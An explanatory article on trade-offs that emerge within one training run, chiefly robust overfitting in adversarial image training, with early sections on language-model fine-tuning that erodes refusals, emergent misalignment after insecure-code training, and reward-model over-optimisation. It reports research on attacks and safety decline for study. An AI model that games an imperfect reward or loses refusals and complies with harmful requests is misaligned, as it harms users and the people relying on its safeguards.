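# Trade-offs that emerge over a single training run, such as robust overfitting

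## What does it mean for a trade-off to emerge during one training run?

A within-run trade-off occurs when one measure of a neural network improves over some stretch of a training run while another gets worse. Training turns the network into a finished model through a long series of small adjustments. Researchers can measure the network at any point in the run, and they often track several things at once, such as how well it does its task, how well it holds up under attack, and whether it refuses dangerous requests.

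In a well-known example from image recognition, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a classifier to sort small photographs by what they show. During training, a program altered each photograph slightly, within a set limit, to make the classifier err. This method, called adversarial training, is meant to produce a classifier that such alterations cannot easily fool. They tracked robust test error, the share of new images that the classifier gets wrong when the images are altered in this way. Robust test error was 43.2% shortly after they first cut the learning rate (roughly, the size of each adjustment to the classifier), but it had risen to 51.4% by the end of the run.

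The training loss kept falling until the end of the run, but the final model was less robust than an earlier checkpoint.

### The vocabulary of a training run

Training lowers the loss, a measure of how far a model's predictions are from the right answers. The network computes its predictions from a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss on them. It then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. This update is called a gradient step, or a step. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. With 1,000 examples in batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*). The image classifier trained for many epochs, while some of the language-model runs that matter for safety last only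 one.

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. If it is too low, training takes too long, and if it is too high, the loss may never settle. Many runs therefore begin with a high rate and lower it as they go, which is called learning-rate decay. Some schedules lower it gradually and others in sudden cuts. The low point of 43.2% came just after a sudden cut, but a sudden cut isn't needed for the later rise. When Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules, the curves were smoother but still turned upward.

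A model's score on the examples it trained on is a poor guide to its score on new ones, so researchers split their data into three sets. They use the training set to compute the gradient steps. They don't train on the validation set, but check the model against it repeatedly to make choices such as when to stop. They keep the test set for a final estimate and don't use it to make any of those choices.

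A model overfits when it matches its training set so closely that it does badly on new data. The usual sign is that training loss keeps falling while validation loss levels off or rises. Early stopping is an old remedy that involves ending training when the validation score stops improving, or going back to the weights from that point.

Returning to earlier weights requires a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights at one point in a run. Engineers keep checkpoints for a practical reason. Google notes that a run that stops on an error can restart from one, possibly on different hardware. Checkpoints are also useful for studying trade-offs, because each one is a complete model that researchers can test in the same way as a finished one. Plotting the results of one test across a run's checkpoints gives a curve, and the best-final gap is the difference between the best value on that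 curve and the value at the end.

In ordinary deep learning, few people worry about this gap. Saving the best checkpoint is common practice, but as Rice and colleagues point out, test loss without an attacker tends to improve gradually throughout training, so the best checkpoint is usually one from the end. People therefore tend to train for as long as their compute budget allows, which is harmless when every measure that matters follows the same pattern as ordinary test loss.

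Language models go through several kinds of training in succession, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual order. In pretraining, developers expose a network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. They then fine-tune the model on chosen data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are typically examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the training program rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. The reward may come from human judgements, or from an automatic check where one exists, as in mathematics and programming.

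Fine-tuning can damage good behaviour that a model learned in earlier training, whereas a network that starts from random weights has none to lose. For example, a chat model has usually learned to refuse harmful requests before a company fine-tunes it for its own purposes, and the fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce those refusals.

### One run, or many finished models

A trade-off within a training run involves two metrics. The task metric measures how well the model has learned what the run is meant to teach. The safety metric measures any property that people want for safety, such as accuracy under attack, refusal of harmful requests, or truthfulness. The trade-off is defined over a range of training steps rather than the whole run, because both metrics may rise together for the first half and diverge only afterwards.

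Much of the discussion about safety and capability relies on a different kind of evidence, comparisons between finished models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's results on a dozen ability tests into a single capability score for several dozen language models. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. More capable chat models mostly did better on MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences, with a correlation of 78.7%.

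A correlation of this kind includes only one point per model, so it doesn't show how each model's scores changed during training. Every model could have had a better safety score earlier in training, and the correlation might look exactly the same.

The two kinds of evidence can show opposite trends within one set of experiments. Rice and colleagues also trained networks of different widths. The wider networks reached lower robust error, but at every width, training past the best point made the network less robust. Comparing only the finished networks would show the benefit of width but not the decline during training.

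A single run has the advantage of keeping the network, data and training method fixed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of training. Under a decay schedule, the learning rate falls during the run, so a later checkpoint has had more steps, and the added steps used a lower learning rate.

### Three shapes of decline

The image classifier's curve is a case of peak then decline, in which robustness improves for a good part of the run and then gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. They trained language models to score well with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. A second, larger reward model stood in for human judgement, and during this training its score served only as a check. As training raised the first model's score,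 the second model's score rose at first and later fell. They plotted this against KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's outputs have moved from where they started, rather than against training steps. In their reinforcement learning runs that distance only grew as training went on, so the curve still runs from early to late in training.

In other runs, safety erodes steadily from the start. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on school mathematics problems mixed with some harmful examples. Over the epochs, the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely fell, as did the probability it gave to words typical of its refusals, such as "cannot". Because part of the data taught the model to comply with harmful requests, the results don't show what training on the mathematics alone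 would have done. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful examples alone, using just ten. The internal activity associated with refusing weakened steadily, while the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out, rose.

In the third shape, the trade-off appears late, after a flat stretch. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow task such as writing insecure code begins to behave harmfully on unrelated questions. The runs lasted one epoch, about 40 steps, with a checkpoint roughly every five. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters), the alignment measure stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had already learned 93.3% of the coding task, and then worsened sharply.

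In that result, step 8 of 40 is late only relative to the task, which the model had nearly mastered by then. Schreiber and Goldstein measured the difference in alignment between a model trained on insecure code and a twin trained on secure code, so the flat stretch is relative to that baseline. Fine-tuning on secure code also damages alignment somewhat, and the subtraction removes any damage the twins share. The raw alignment score could therefore fall during the same steps.

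A flat stretch also doesn't guarantee that the rest of the run will be flat. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) presents a method that penalises changes in certain internal features of a model to prevent emergent misalignment. The method worked well over the usual single epoch, but the misalignment eventually came back when training continued for further epochs with the penalty still in place.

The benefit of stopping earlier depends on the shape. After a peak, returning to the peak checkpoint recovers the best value, which is better than the value at the start. Under steady erosion, the untouched model is the safest checkpoint, and any progress on the task comes with some loss of safety. With late onset, an earlier checkpoint may have most of the task performance and little of the harm, as in the DeepSeek run.

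The shape a researcher sees also depends on when and how often they measure. A run that ends at its peak shows only improvement, but if measurement starts at the peak, the same run seems to decline steadily. *Safety Offset Learning (2026)*, which examines how harmless-looking fine-tuning data can weaken refusals, reports its main comparison at step 300 but extends some analyses to step 1,000 to check whether the loss of safety persists. When checkpoints are widely spaced, researchers can place an onset only somewhere between two saves.

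### Four possible causes

A safety metric can fall while the task metric rises for at least four reasons:

- Overfitting to the training set: the model learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for new ones.
- Forgetting: the updates that teach a new task disturb behaviour that earlier training had put in place.
- Over-optimising an imperfect score: training keeps raising a stand-in for the real aim after the two have separated.
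- A real conflict between two goals: near the limit of what the model can do, no available setting of the weights improves both.

The classifier and reward-model runs both peak and then decline, but for different reasons, so the shape of the curve alone can't distinguish them. Rice and colleagues trained directly for robustness, but the gains on training images failed to carry over to new ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score was faulty because the reward model only approximated the judge it stood in for. They connect their result with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

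Steady erosion is just as ambiguous. It looks like forgetting, and in many runs it may be. *RefusalGuard* argues that generic forgetting does not adequately explain its results, and that fine-tuning damages a specific internal structure that refusal depends on. Its evidence is that this structure and the model's outward safety deteriorated together. That fits its account, but it would also fit a broader loss that included the refusal structure.

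When one measure improves during a run and another gets worse, the cause may be the training method rather than a conflict between the two goals. *StepSafe* (2026) compared three reinforcement learning methods over 250 training steps, measuring usefulness and attack success every ten steps. With one standard method, a version of GRPO, usefulness rose while protection against attacks got worse. With a second, the run alternated between favoring usefulness and favoring protection. With the paper's own method, both improved. Developers comparing their own method with its rivals have an interest in the outcome, but if the result holds, the trade-off in the GRPO run came from the training method and was not forced by the two goals, at least at the levels those runs reached.

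Sometimes a change of settings is enough to avoid most of a trade-off. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) used plain supervised fine-tuning and varied the learning rate and batch size. Some combinations taught the new task about equally well but differed greatly in how much the model forgot. A researcher who had run only the most damaging combination would have seen a clear decline, but could not have known from that run that gentler settings would have avoided most of the forgetting.

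## What happens to robustness as adversarial training continues?

Adversarial training guards against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made networks misclassify photographs by adding changes that people can hardly see. They searched for changes that increased the network's prediction error as much as possible. A change made for one network could also cause errors in another network trained on a different part of the data.

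*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples as the effect of many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have an average magnitude of *m*. If every input value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε*mn*. With thousands of input values, this change can be large even when ε is too small to notice. Neural networks aren't linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

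### The attack and the training objective

Robustness is defined relative to a limit on what an attacker may change. Researchers write the change to an image as δ, which has one number for each colour value, and cap its size at ε (epsilon). The l-infinity norm measures the size of δ as the largest change to any single value. The l-2 norm measures it as a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

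Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 3,072 values. An l-2 limit of 128/255 lets the attacker change one value by up to 128 levels, or all of them by up to about 2.3 levels each.

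Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another. For a set of training images it is:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is a training image, y_i is its correct label, f_θ is the network with weights θ, and ℓ is the loss. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging change allowed for each image. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases.

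The inner problem is too hard to solve exactly for networks of a useful size, so training programs approximate it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an l-infinity limit works as follows:

1. Start from the image plus a random change within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, which shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
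3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

In symbols, each round replaces δ with

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)$$

In most of their experiments, Rice and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, which is enough for a pixel value to cross the whole allowed range, from eight levels below the original to eight above. The training program then uses the altered images to take one gradient step on the weights. It has to attack the next batch afresh because the weights have changed, which slows training by a factor roughly equal to the number of attack steps.

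Because PGD only approximates the worst-case attack, robust error is measured against a particular attack. A better attack may find damaging changes that PGD missed, so the measured error is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. They also plotted the loss over the run, but only on altered training images. The loss fell steadily, with sharp drops when they cut the learning rate, and they took this to mean that training was producing "an increasingly robust classifier". Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment and also measured robust error on test images throughout the run.

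### Robust error and clean error

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Rice and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. They used the same cuts for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but started at 0.01. For ImageNet, which has much larger photographs and a thousand classes, they continued training robust models that others had already trained.

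The best robust error is the lowest that any checkpoint reaches on the test set, and the final robust error is an average over the last five epochs. Clean error is the share of unaltered test images that the same models get wrong.

| Data and limit | Robust error, best to final (%) | Change (points) | Clean error, best to final (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, l-infinity 8/255 | 39.0 to 45.6 | +6.6 | 10.2 to 10.0 | −0.2 |
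| SVHN, l-2 128/255 | 25.2 to 26.4 | +1.2 | 7.2 to 7.0 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 43.2 to 51.4 | +8.2 | 13.9 to 13.4 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, l-2 128/255 | 28.4 to 31.1 | +2.7 | 11.3 to 11.0 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 71.9 to 78.6 | +6.7 | 47.3 to 45.9 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, l-2 128/255 | 56.8 to 62.5 | +5.7 | 37.5 to 39.9 | +2.4 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 62.7 to 85.5 | +22.8 | 37.0 to 50.5 | +13.5 |
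| ImageNet, l-2 | 63.0 to 94.8 | +31.8 | 40.1 to 63.2 | +23.1 |

In all eight runs, robust error reached a minimum and then rose. Picking the minimum of a noisy curve exaggerates the gap between the lowest and final error, but on the three smaller datasets the final robust error varied by less than half a percentage point between epochs, so noise explains little of the gap.

Clean error changes less consistently. In the CIFAR-10 run with the l-infinity limit, it fell by half a percentage point between the best checkpoint and the final model, while robust error rose by 8.2 points. On the dataset's 10,000 test images, that means about 50 more unaltered images classified correctly and about 820 more misclassified under attack. This is a trade-off within a single run, but the loss is much larger than the gain. The two SVHN gains in clean accuracy are so small that ordinary variation between epochs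 could explain them.

In the CIFAR-100 run with the l-2 limit and in both ImageNet runs, clean and robust error both increased, so choosing the earlier checkpoint required no trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

The ImageNet figures need some caution because the final errors in the l-infinity run varied widely from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points for robust error and 14.3 for clean error. The rise in clean error in that run is no larger than this variation. The rise in robust error under the l-2 limit is much clearer, at 31.8 points against a standard deviation of 1.2. (The paper gives that limit inconsistently, as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.) In the l-infinity run, continued training lowered robust error before raising it, from 66.4% at the start to 62.7% at the best checkpoint.

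A network can lose robustness on an image that it still classifies correctly when unattacked. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined CIFAR-style test images that the best checkpoint classified correctly under a 20-step attack and the last checkpoint did not. The last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of these images correctly without the attack, so measuring clean accuracy alone would miss nearly all of this loss of robustness.

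### The role of the learning rate

Rice and colleagues found the later rise in robust error, which they call robust overfitting, under smoother learning-rate schedules too. They tested four on a smaller network, a ResNet-18:

- many small cuts, of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs
- a steady decline from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve from 0.1 down to zero over 200 epochs
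- a cyclic schedule that climbs from zero to 0.2 and then returns to zero

None of the other schedules reached a robust error as low as the original schedule's best of 46.7%. A sudden cut in the learning rate therefore seems to produce higher peak robustness as well as a more visible decline afterward.

The cyclic schedule was a partial exception, because its best checkpoint came near the end of the run. In a separate experiment with an attack that needed less compute, a 50-epoch cyclic run ended at 53.2% robust error, about as good as the 53.7% at the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run with sudden learning-rate cuts. The final model was worse when the cyclic run had too few epochs, and overfitting returned when it had too many. The schedule avoided the decline by finishing near the peak, so it is hard to count as a cure for overfitting.

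Tuning the original schedule made a small difference. Lowering the learning rate after the first cut from 0.01 to 0.006 improved the best robust error from 46.7% to 46.0%, while raising the rate to 0.05 increased the error to 49.3%. Robust overfitting still occurred with these settings.

On SVHN, robust error began to rise before any cut to the learning rate. In the l-2 run, the rise began after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. Those runs started at 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reach only at epoch 100. The ImageNet runs also fit this explanation, since the l-infinity model deteriorated at a constant 0.001 and the l-2 model changed little until its rate fell to 0.001. The explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in many other ways, and a CIFAR-10 run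 that started at 0.01 would test it more directly.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, doesn't seem to be responsible for robust overfitting either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compared Muon, a newer optimiser, with the stochastic gradient descent that Rice and colleagues used. The test counted an image as correct only if the network withstood attacks under several norms. By epochs 10 to 15, Muon had reached 40–44% accuracy on this test, compared with 25–35% for stochastic gradient descent. But in several Muon runs, the last checkpoint was much less robust than the best one.

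### Larger and smaller perturbations

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) reproduced the original finding in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and it was most robust at epoch 108. They then repeated the training with the attacker's l-infinity limit set to 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. The decline in robust test accuracy was slight at 2/255 and became more severe as the limit grew. The slight decline at 2/255 makes sense, since adversarial training with a limit of zero is ordinary training, which rarely shows such a decline.

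The gap between the best and last checkpoints shrinks again when the perturbation limit rises above 8/255. Robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points at 8/255 (from 47.8% at the best checkpoint to 42.5% at the last), 4.6 points at 12/255 (from 38.7% to 34.1%) and 3.2 points at 16/255 (from 31.3% to 28.1%). Wei and colleagues describe this as milder overfitting. But the models with larger limits also had lower peak robust accuracy, and the loss was between 10% and 12% of the peak in all three cases, so by that measure overfitting levels off beyond 8/255.

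### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with multi-step attacks takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried using a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by the full ε. This finds the worst case if the loss is linear across the allowed range, but it can land far from the worst case if the loss curves. You and Lee (2025) point out in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* that a step of fixed size also leaves most of the allowed range unexplored.

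Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that networks trained with FGSM at large perturbation limits had no robustness to PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that these networks are robust at first but lose their robustness within a couple of epochs, which they named catastrophic overfitting. One of their CIFAR-10 networks finished with 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. When they started each FGSM attack from a random point instead of the original image, the network finished with 85.3% clean accuracy and 44.0% accuracy under PGD.

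Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in much finer detail. In a plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. When Pan repeated the training with checkpoints every 25 batches, the collapse took only about 75 batches. Across one 100-batch interval, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network remained robust to FGSM throughout.

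Before the collapse, FGSM and PGD moved the colour values in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Afterwards the similarity was zero. The gradient at the original image no longer pointed towards damaging changes, although such changes still existed nearby, a problem called gradient masking. FGSM had become harmless, so the program was effectively training on clean images, which would explain why clean accuracy improved. The collapse was hard to detect from the training loss. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones, the loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while PGD accuracy fell by about 70% or more.

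Rice and colleagues distinguish robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting by how each can be detected. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails against PGD even on its training images, because it has only learned to resist a weaker attack. Wong and colleagues could therefore detect it by running five-step PGD on a single training batch at the end of each epoch. In robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting the training attack on its training images but gets worse at resisting the same attack on new images, so detecting it requires held-out data.

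Detecting catastrophic overfitting requires a strong enough attack. Pan found that the collapsed network had 86% accuracy against a three-step PGD attack with small steps, higher than before the collapse. Ten-step PGD usually exposed the failure, but in one run of a different training method, even robustness measured with that attack was high on validation images after the network had lost its robustness on the test set.

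Training that avoids catastrophic overfitting can still lead to robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM from random starting points, the step size of 10/255 that earlier work had recommended eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 prevented this, but robust error still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end of training, while clean error fell from 13.6% to 12.4%.

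Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the network to more varied changes, since plain FGSM almost always pushes each colour value to the edge of the allowed range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by modifying ten-step PGD training, and concluded that variety was not crucial. The modified version reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for the standard one. They argue instead that a random start makes the total change smaller on average, which keeps it in a region where the loss is closer to a straight line. This also fits their finding that a random start stops working at larger limits. Even at the usual limit, the protection can be temporary. In the CIFAR-10 runs in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia,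 Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Stopping before the collapse saves some robustness but can lower clean accuracy. When Wong and colleagues did this in the run that had ended at 0.00%, they kept 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was 71.1% instead of 85.2%. Pan instead lets training continue and resets the weights to their running average whenever robust validation accuracy drops by more than eight points. None of four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard ended in collapse, whereas half of the runs without it did. With only four runs, Pan calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The safeguard also failed with plain FGSM training, where the running average loses its robustness too.

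## Why does robust accuracy fall while the training loss improves?

In robust overfitting, the network must be fitting something in its training images that doesn't hold for new ones. Researchers disagree about what that is, and about why ordinary training rarely causes a similar decline in accuracy even though it can also fit its training images almost perfectly.

### A lower learning rate upsets the balance

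Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, treat adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which changes the weights to lower the loss, and an attacker, which changes the images to raise it. When they kept the learning rate at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the game settled into a balance, and robust accuracy stayed roughly level on both training and test images. When they lowered the rate, robust overfitting followed, no matter which epoch they lowered it in.

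Their explanation uses the distinction between robust and non-robust features that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2019. A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps predict an image's class but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. Suppose the attacker adds faint cat-like patterns to a training photograph of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. At a high learning rate, the network can't fit such fine detail, so it keeps making the mistake. At a lower rate, it can draw more intricate boundaries around individual images, and it learns to classify the altered photograph as a dog.

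In doing so, the network has also learned that those faint cat patterns indicate a dog. A new photograph of a cat naturally contains the same patterns, so an attacker no longer has to add anything dog-like and can make the network classify it as a dog by strengthening them.

Wang and colleagues collected altered training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Without a cut in the learning rate, later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly. After a cut, they classified most of the images correctly, but accuracy on test images did not improve by a similar amount. To check that such images contain patterns from the wrong class, Wang and colleagues relabelled each one with the class the network had mistaken it for and continued training on the relabelled images without an attack. The resulting network classified more than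 55% of ordinary test photographs correctly. With random labels, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance.

The mechanism's most distinctive prediction is that errors should reverse direction. If the network mistook many training dogs for cats before the cut, it should mistake more test cats for dogs afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation grew after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. It also appeared under cosine and linear schedules, where the rate falls gradually. A general explanation of overfitting wouldn't predict the reversal, so this is good evidence for their mechanism. However, the table of which classes the network confuses became symmetric immediately after the cut, while robustness declines over many epochs. The lower learning rate may produce some of the symmetry by itself.

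Overfitting also depends on the strength of the trainer and the attacker. Larger cuts to the learning rate, up to a factor of 20, steadily worsened overfitting. Overfitting again peaked at a moderate perturbation limit, here about 10/255. On this account, a weak attacker adds few misleading patterns to memorise, and a very strong one adds patterns that the model can't fit even at the lower learning rate.

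### Memorising hard examples

The game account doesn't specify which training images cause robust accuracy to fall. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) attribute the fall to images whose labels assign too much confidence. Training normally uses one-hot labels, which assign 100% probability to the correct class and zero to every other. Some photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can push them closer still. Full confidence is then unsuitable for the altered photograph, even though the label is right for the original. Dong and colleagues call such labels noisy and argue that robustness falls once the network memorises them.

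Networks have enough capacity for this kind of memorisation. Dong and colleagues replaced all the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that has a separate loss term for unaltered images. The network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on its training set. Standard adversarial training failed on the same task, but the researchers traced the failure to unstable gradients. Training succeeded when they began with the loss on unaltered images and phased in the adversarial loss.

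They offer two pieces of evidence that hard examples cause the decline. Robust overfitting did not occur when the attacker's limit was small, where one-hot labels should be most suitable. And two networks trained from different random starting weights largely agreed on which training images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Neither result is decisive. The first does not favour this explanation over the others in this section, because they all predict less overfitting under a weak attack. The second shows that difficulty is mostly a property of the data, but it is weak evidence on whether memorising the difficult images lowers test robustness.

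Wang and colleagues object that memorising bad labels can't explain why adversarial training overfits but ordinary training hardly does. The objection seems weak against this version of the idea, because one-hot labels become unsuitable only when an attacker can move images towards another class, and ordinary training has no attacker.

A more direct test is to remove images and see whether the decline goes away. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while leaving out images based on their current loss. Leaving out low-loss images prevented robust overfitting, but leaving out high-loss images did not. They concluded that the harmful examples are the ones that have become too easy for the strength of the attack, and presented this as contradicting Dong and colleagues.

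The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because an image's loss changes during the run. Yu and colleagues separated images that already had a low loss before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100 from those whose loss became low afterwards, and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. An image that the network memorises after the cut moves from high loss to low loss, so the same image can be "hard" before the cut and "low-loss" after it.

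The comparison in the deletion experiment is also uneven, because Yu and colleagues removed low-loss images from the start of training but high-loss images only from around epoch 100, to keep training stable. And removing an image whenever its loss gets low prevents the network from fitting any image closely, whatever the image contains. In the training method they built on this result, a loss counted as low on CIFAR-10 if it was below 1.5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so 1.5 corresponds to a probability of only 22%.

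Yu and colleagues found that removing high-loss images made little difference, but Dong and colleagues got a different result with co-teaching, a method for noisy labels in which two networks choose training examples for each other. In its original form, each network passes on its low-loss examples, so high-loss ones drop out. Co-teaching reduced the gap between the best and final robust accuracy from 7.7 points to 0.8. The two procedures filter images differently, so both results may be correct, but high-loss images can't yet be ruled out as a cause of robust overfitting.

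*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) combined the remedies from the two camps, one that softens the training labels and one that raises the loss on low-loss images. If they acted on separate causes, using both should help more than using either, but the combination was no more robust than the loss-raising method alone. With that method, the network gave the correct class an average probability of only about 0.4 on training images at epoch 200. Both remedies seem to work by preventing confident fits, although the loss-raising method may have already closed most of the gap, leaving little for label softening to improve.

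### Images that a network can't learn robustly

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives "hard" a more exact meaning. It examines training in which a student network learns from a robust teacher's probabilities instead of one-hot labels. For each of several architectures, it compares 60 models from six training methods, each at its most robust epoch. The paper calls the training images that all 60 failed to classify robustly the "robustly unlearnable set". For ResNet-18, this set contains 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Larger networks have smaller sets, so the images depend on features that a smaller network can't represent well under attack, and aren't simply corrupt or mislabelled.

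The paper's mathematical model shows how such images could cause a decline. In it, some training images have a robust feature that the student cannot represent. If the teacher is confident about those images, the student can match it only by memorising random noise in them, and the memorised noise eventually outweighs the robust signal the student had learned. If the teacher is uncertain about them, the student is not pushed to memorise the noise. A one-hot label acts like an extremely confident teacher, so the mathematical model also covers ordinary adversarial training.

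Experiments with real networks fit this account. The student overfitted less when its teacher was the network's own best checkpoint, but its decline got worse when the teacher was the last checkpoint, which had already overfitted.

However, the number of unlearnable images is a poor predictor of how much a network overfits. The table lists the size of each unlearnable set beside the robust test accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured for similar architectures under standard adversarial training.

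| Network | Unlearnable training images | Robust accuracy, best to final (%) | Decline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 51.6 to 50.7 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 52.5 to 46.2 | 6.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 56.6 to 48.5 | 8.1 |

Robust accuracy fell least in the network with the most unlearnable images. A likely reason is that a small network can't memorise these images, at least in 200 epochs. They would then do harm only in a network large enough to memorise them. The figures come from two papers with different training details, so they only suggest a relationship. The mathematical model also assumes far fewer unlearnable images than real networks have, because their number can grow only with the logarithm of the input's dimension.

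### Losing features that classes share

The explanations so far concern something harmful that the network learns. Wei and colleagues argue that it also stops using helpful features that several classes share. For example, cars and trucks both have wheels, so detecting wheels helps the network tell either of them from a frog. But wheels also raise its score for "truck" when the picture shows a car, and with one-hot labels the loss penalises any probability given to "truck". Early in training, the benefit outweighs the penalty. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that belong to a single class, such as the shape of a car's roof.

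To measure this, Wei and colleagues looked at the final layer, where the network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. For every class they recorded how much each feature contributed to the correct score, averaged over attacked test images. They then compared these lists of contributions between classes. If C_ij is the cosine similarity between the lists for classes i and j, their measure of shared-feature use is

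$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{i \neq j} \max(C_{ij},\, 0)$$

The measure has a maximum of 90 with ten classes. In the standard CIFAR-10 run, it was 16.7 at epoch 10 and 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, but 9.0 at the end. The drop was negligible with an attack limit of 2/255, where there is little overfitting, and small when the network learned from a teacher's softer labels. In a network that had gone through catastrophic overfitting, the measure fell to 2.1.

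The same pattern appears on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under l-2 attacks and in a vision transformer, so the association looks solid. It is less clear whether the loss of shared features causes the decline. The network used shared features almost twice as much at epoch 10 as at the end of training, yet its robust accuracy was lower at epoch 10 (36.9% against 42.5%). Robustness must also depend on other things, and the fall in the use of shared features could be a side effect of memorisation.

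Wei and colleagues support the causal claim with a simplified problem. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the other two. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to the exclusive features and w₂ to the shared ones. They prove that minimising the adversarial loss sets w₂ to zero when the attack limit exceeds a threshold. They also prove that raising w₂ from zero to w₁ always increases the chance of a correct answer under attack. Softer labels raise the threshold, so the classifier keeps using shared features under stronger attacks.

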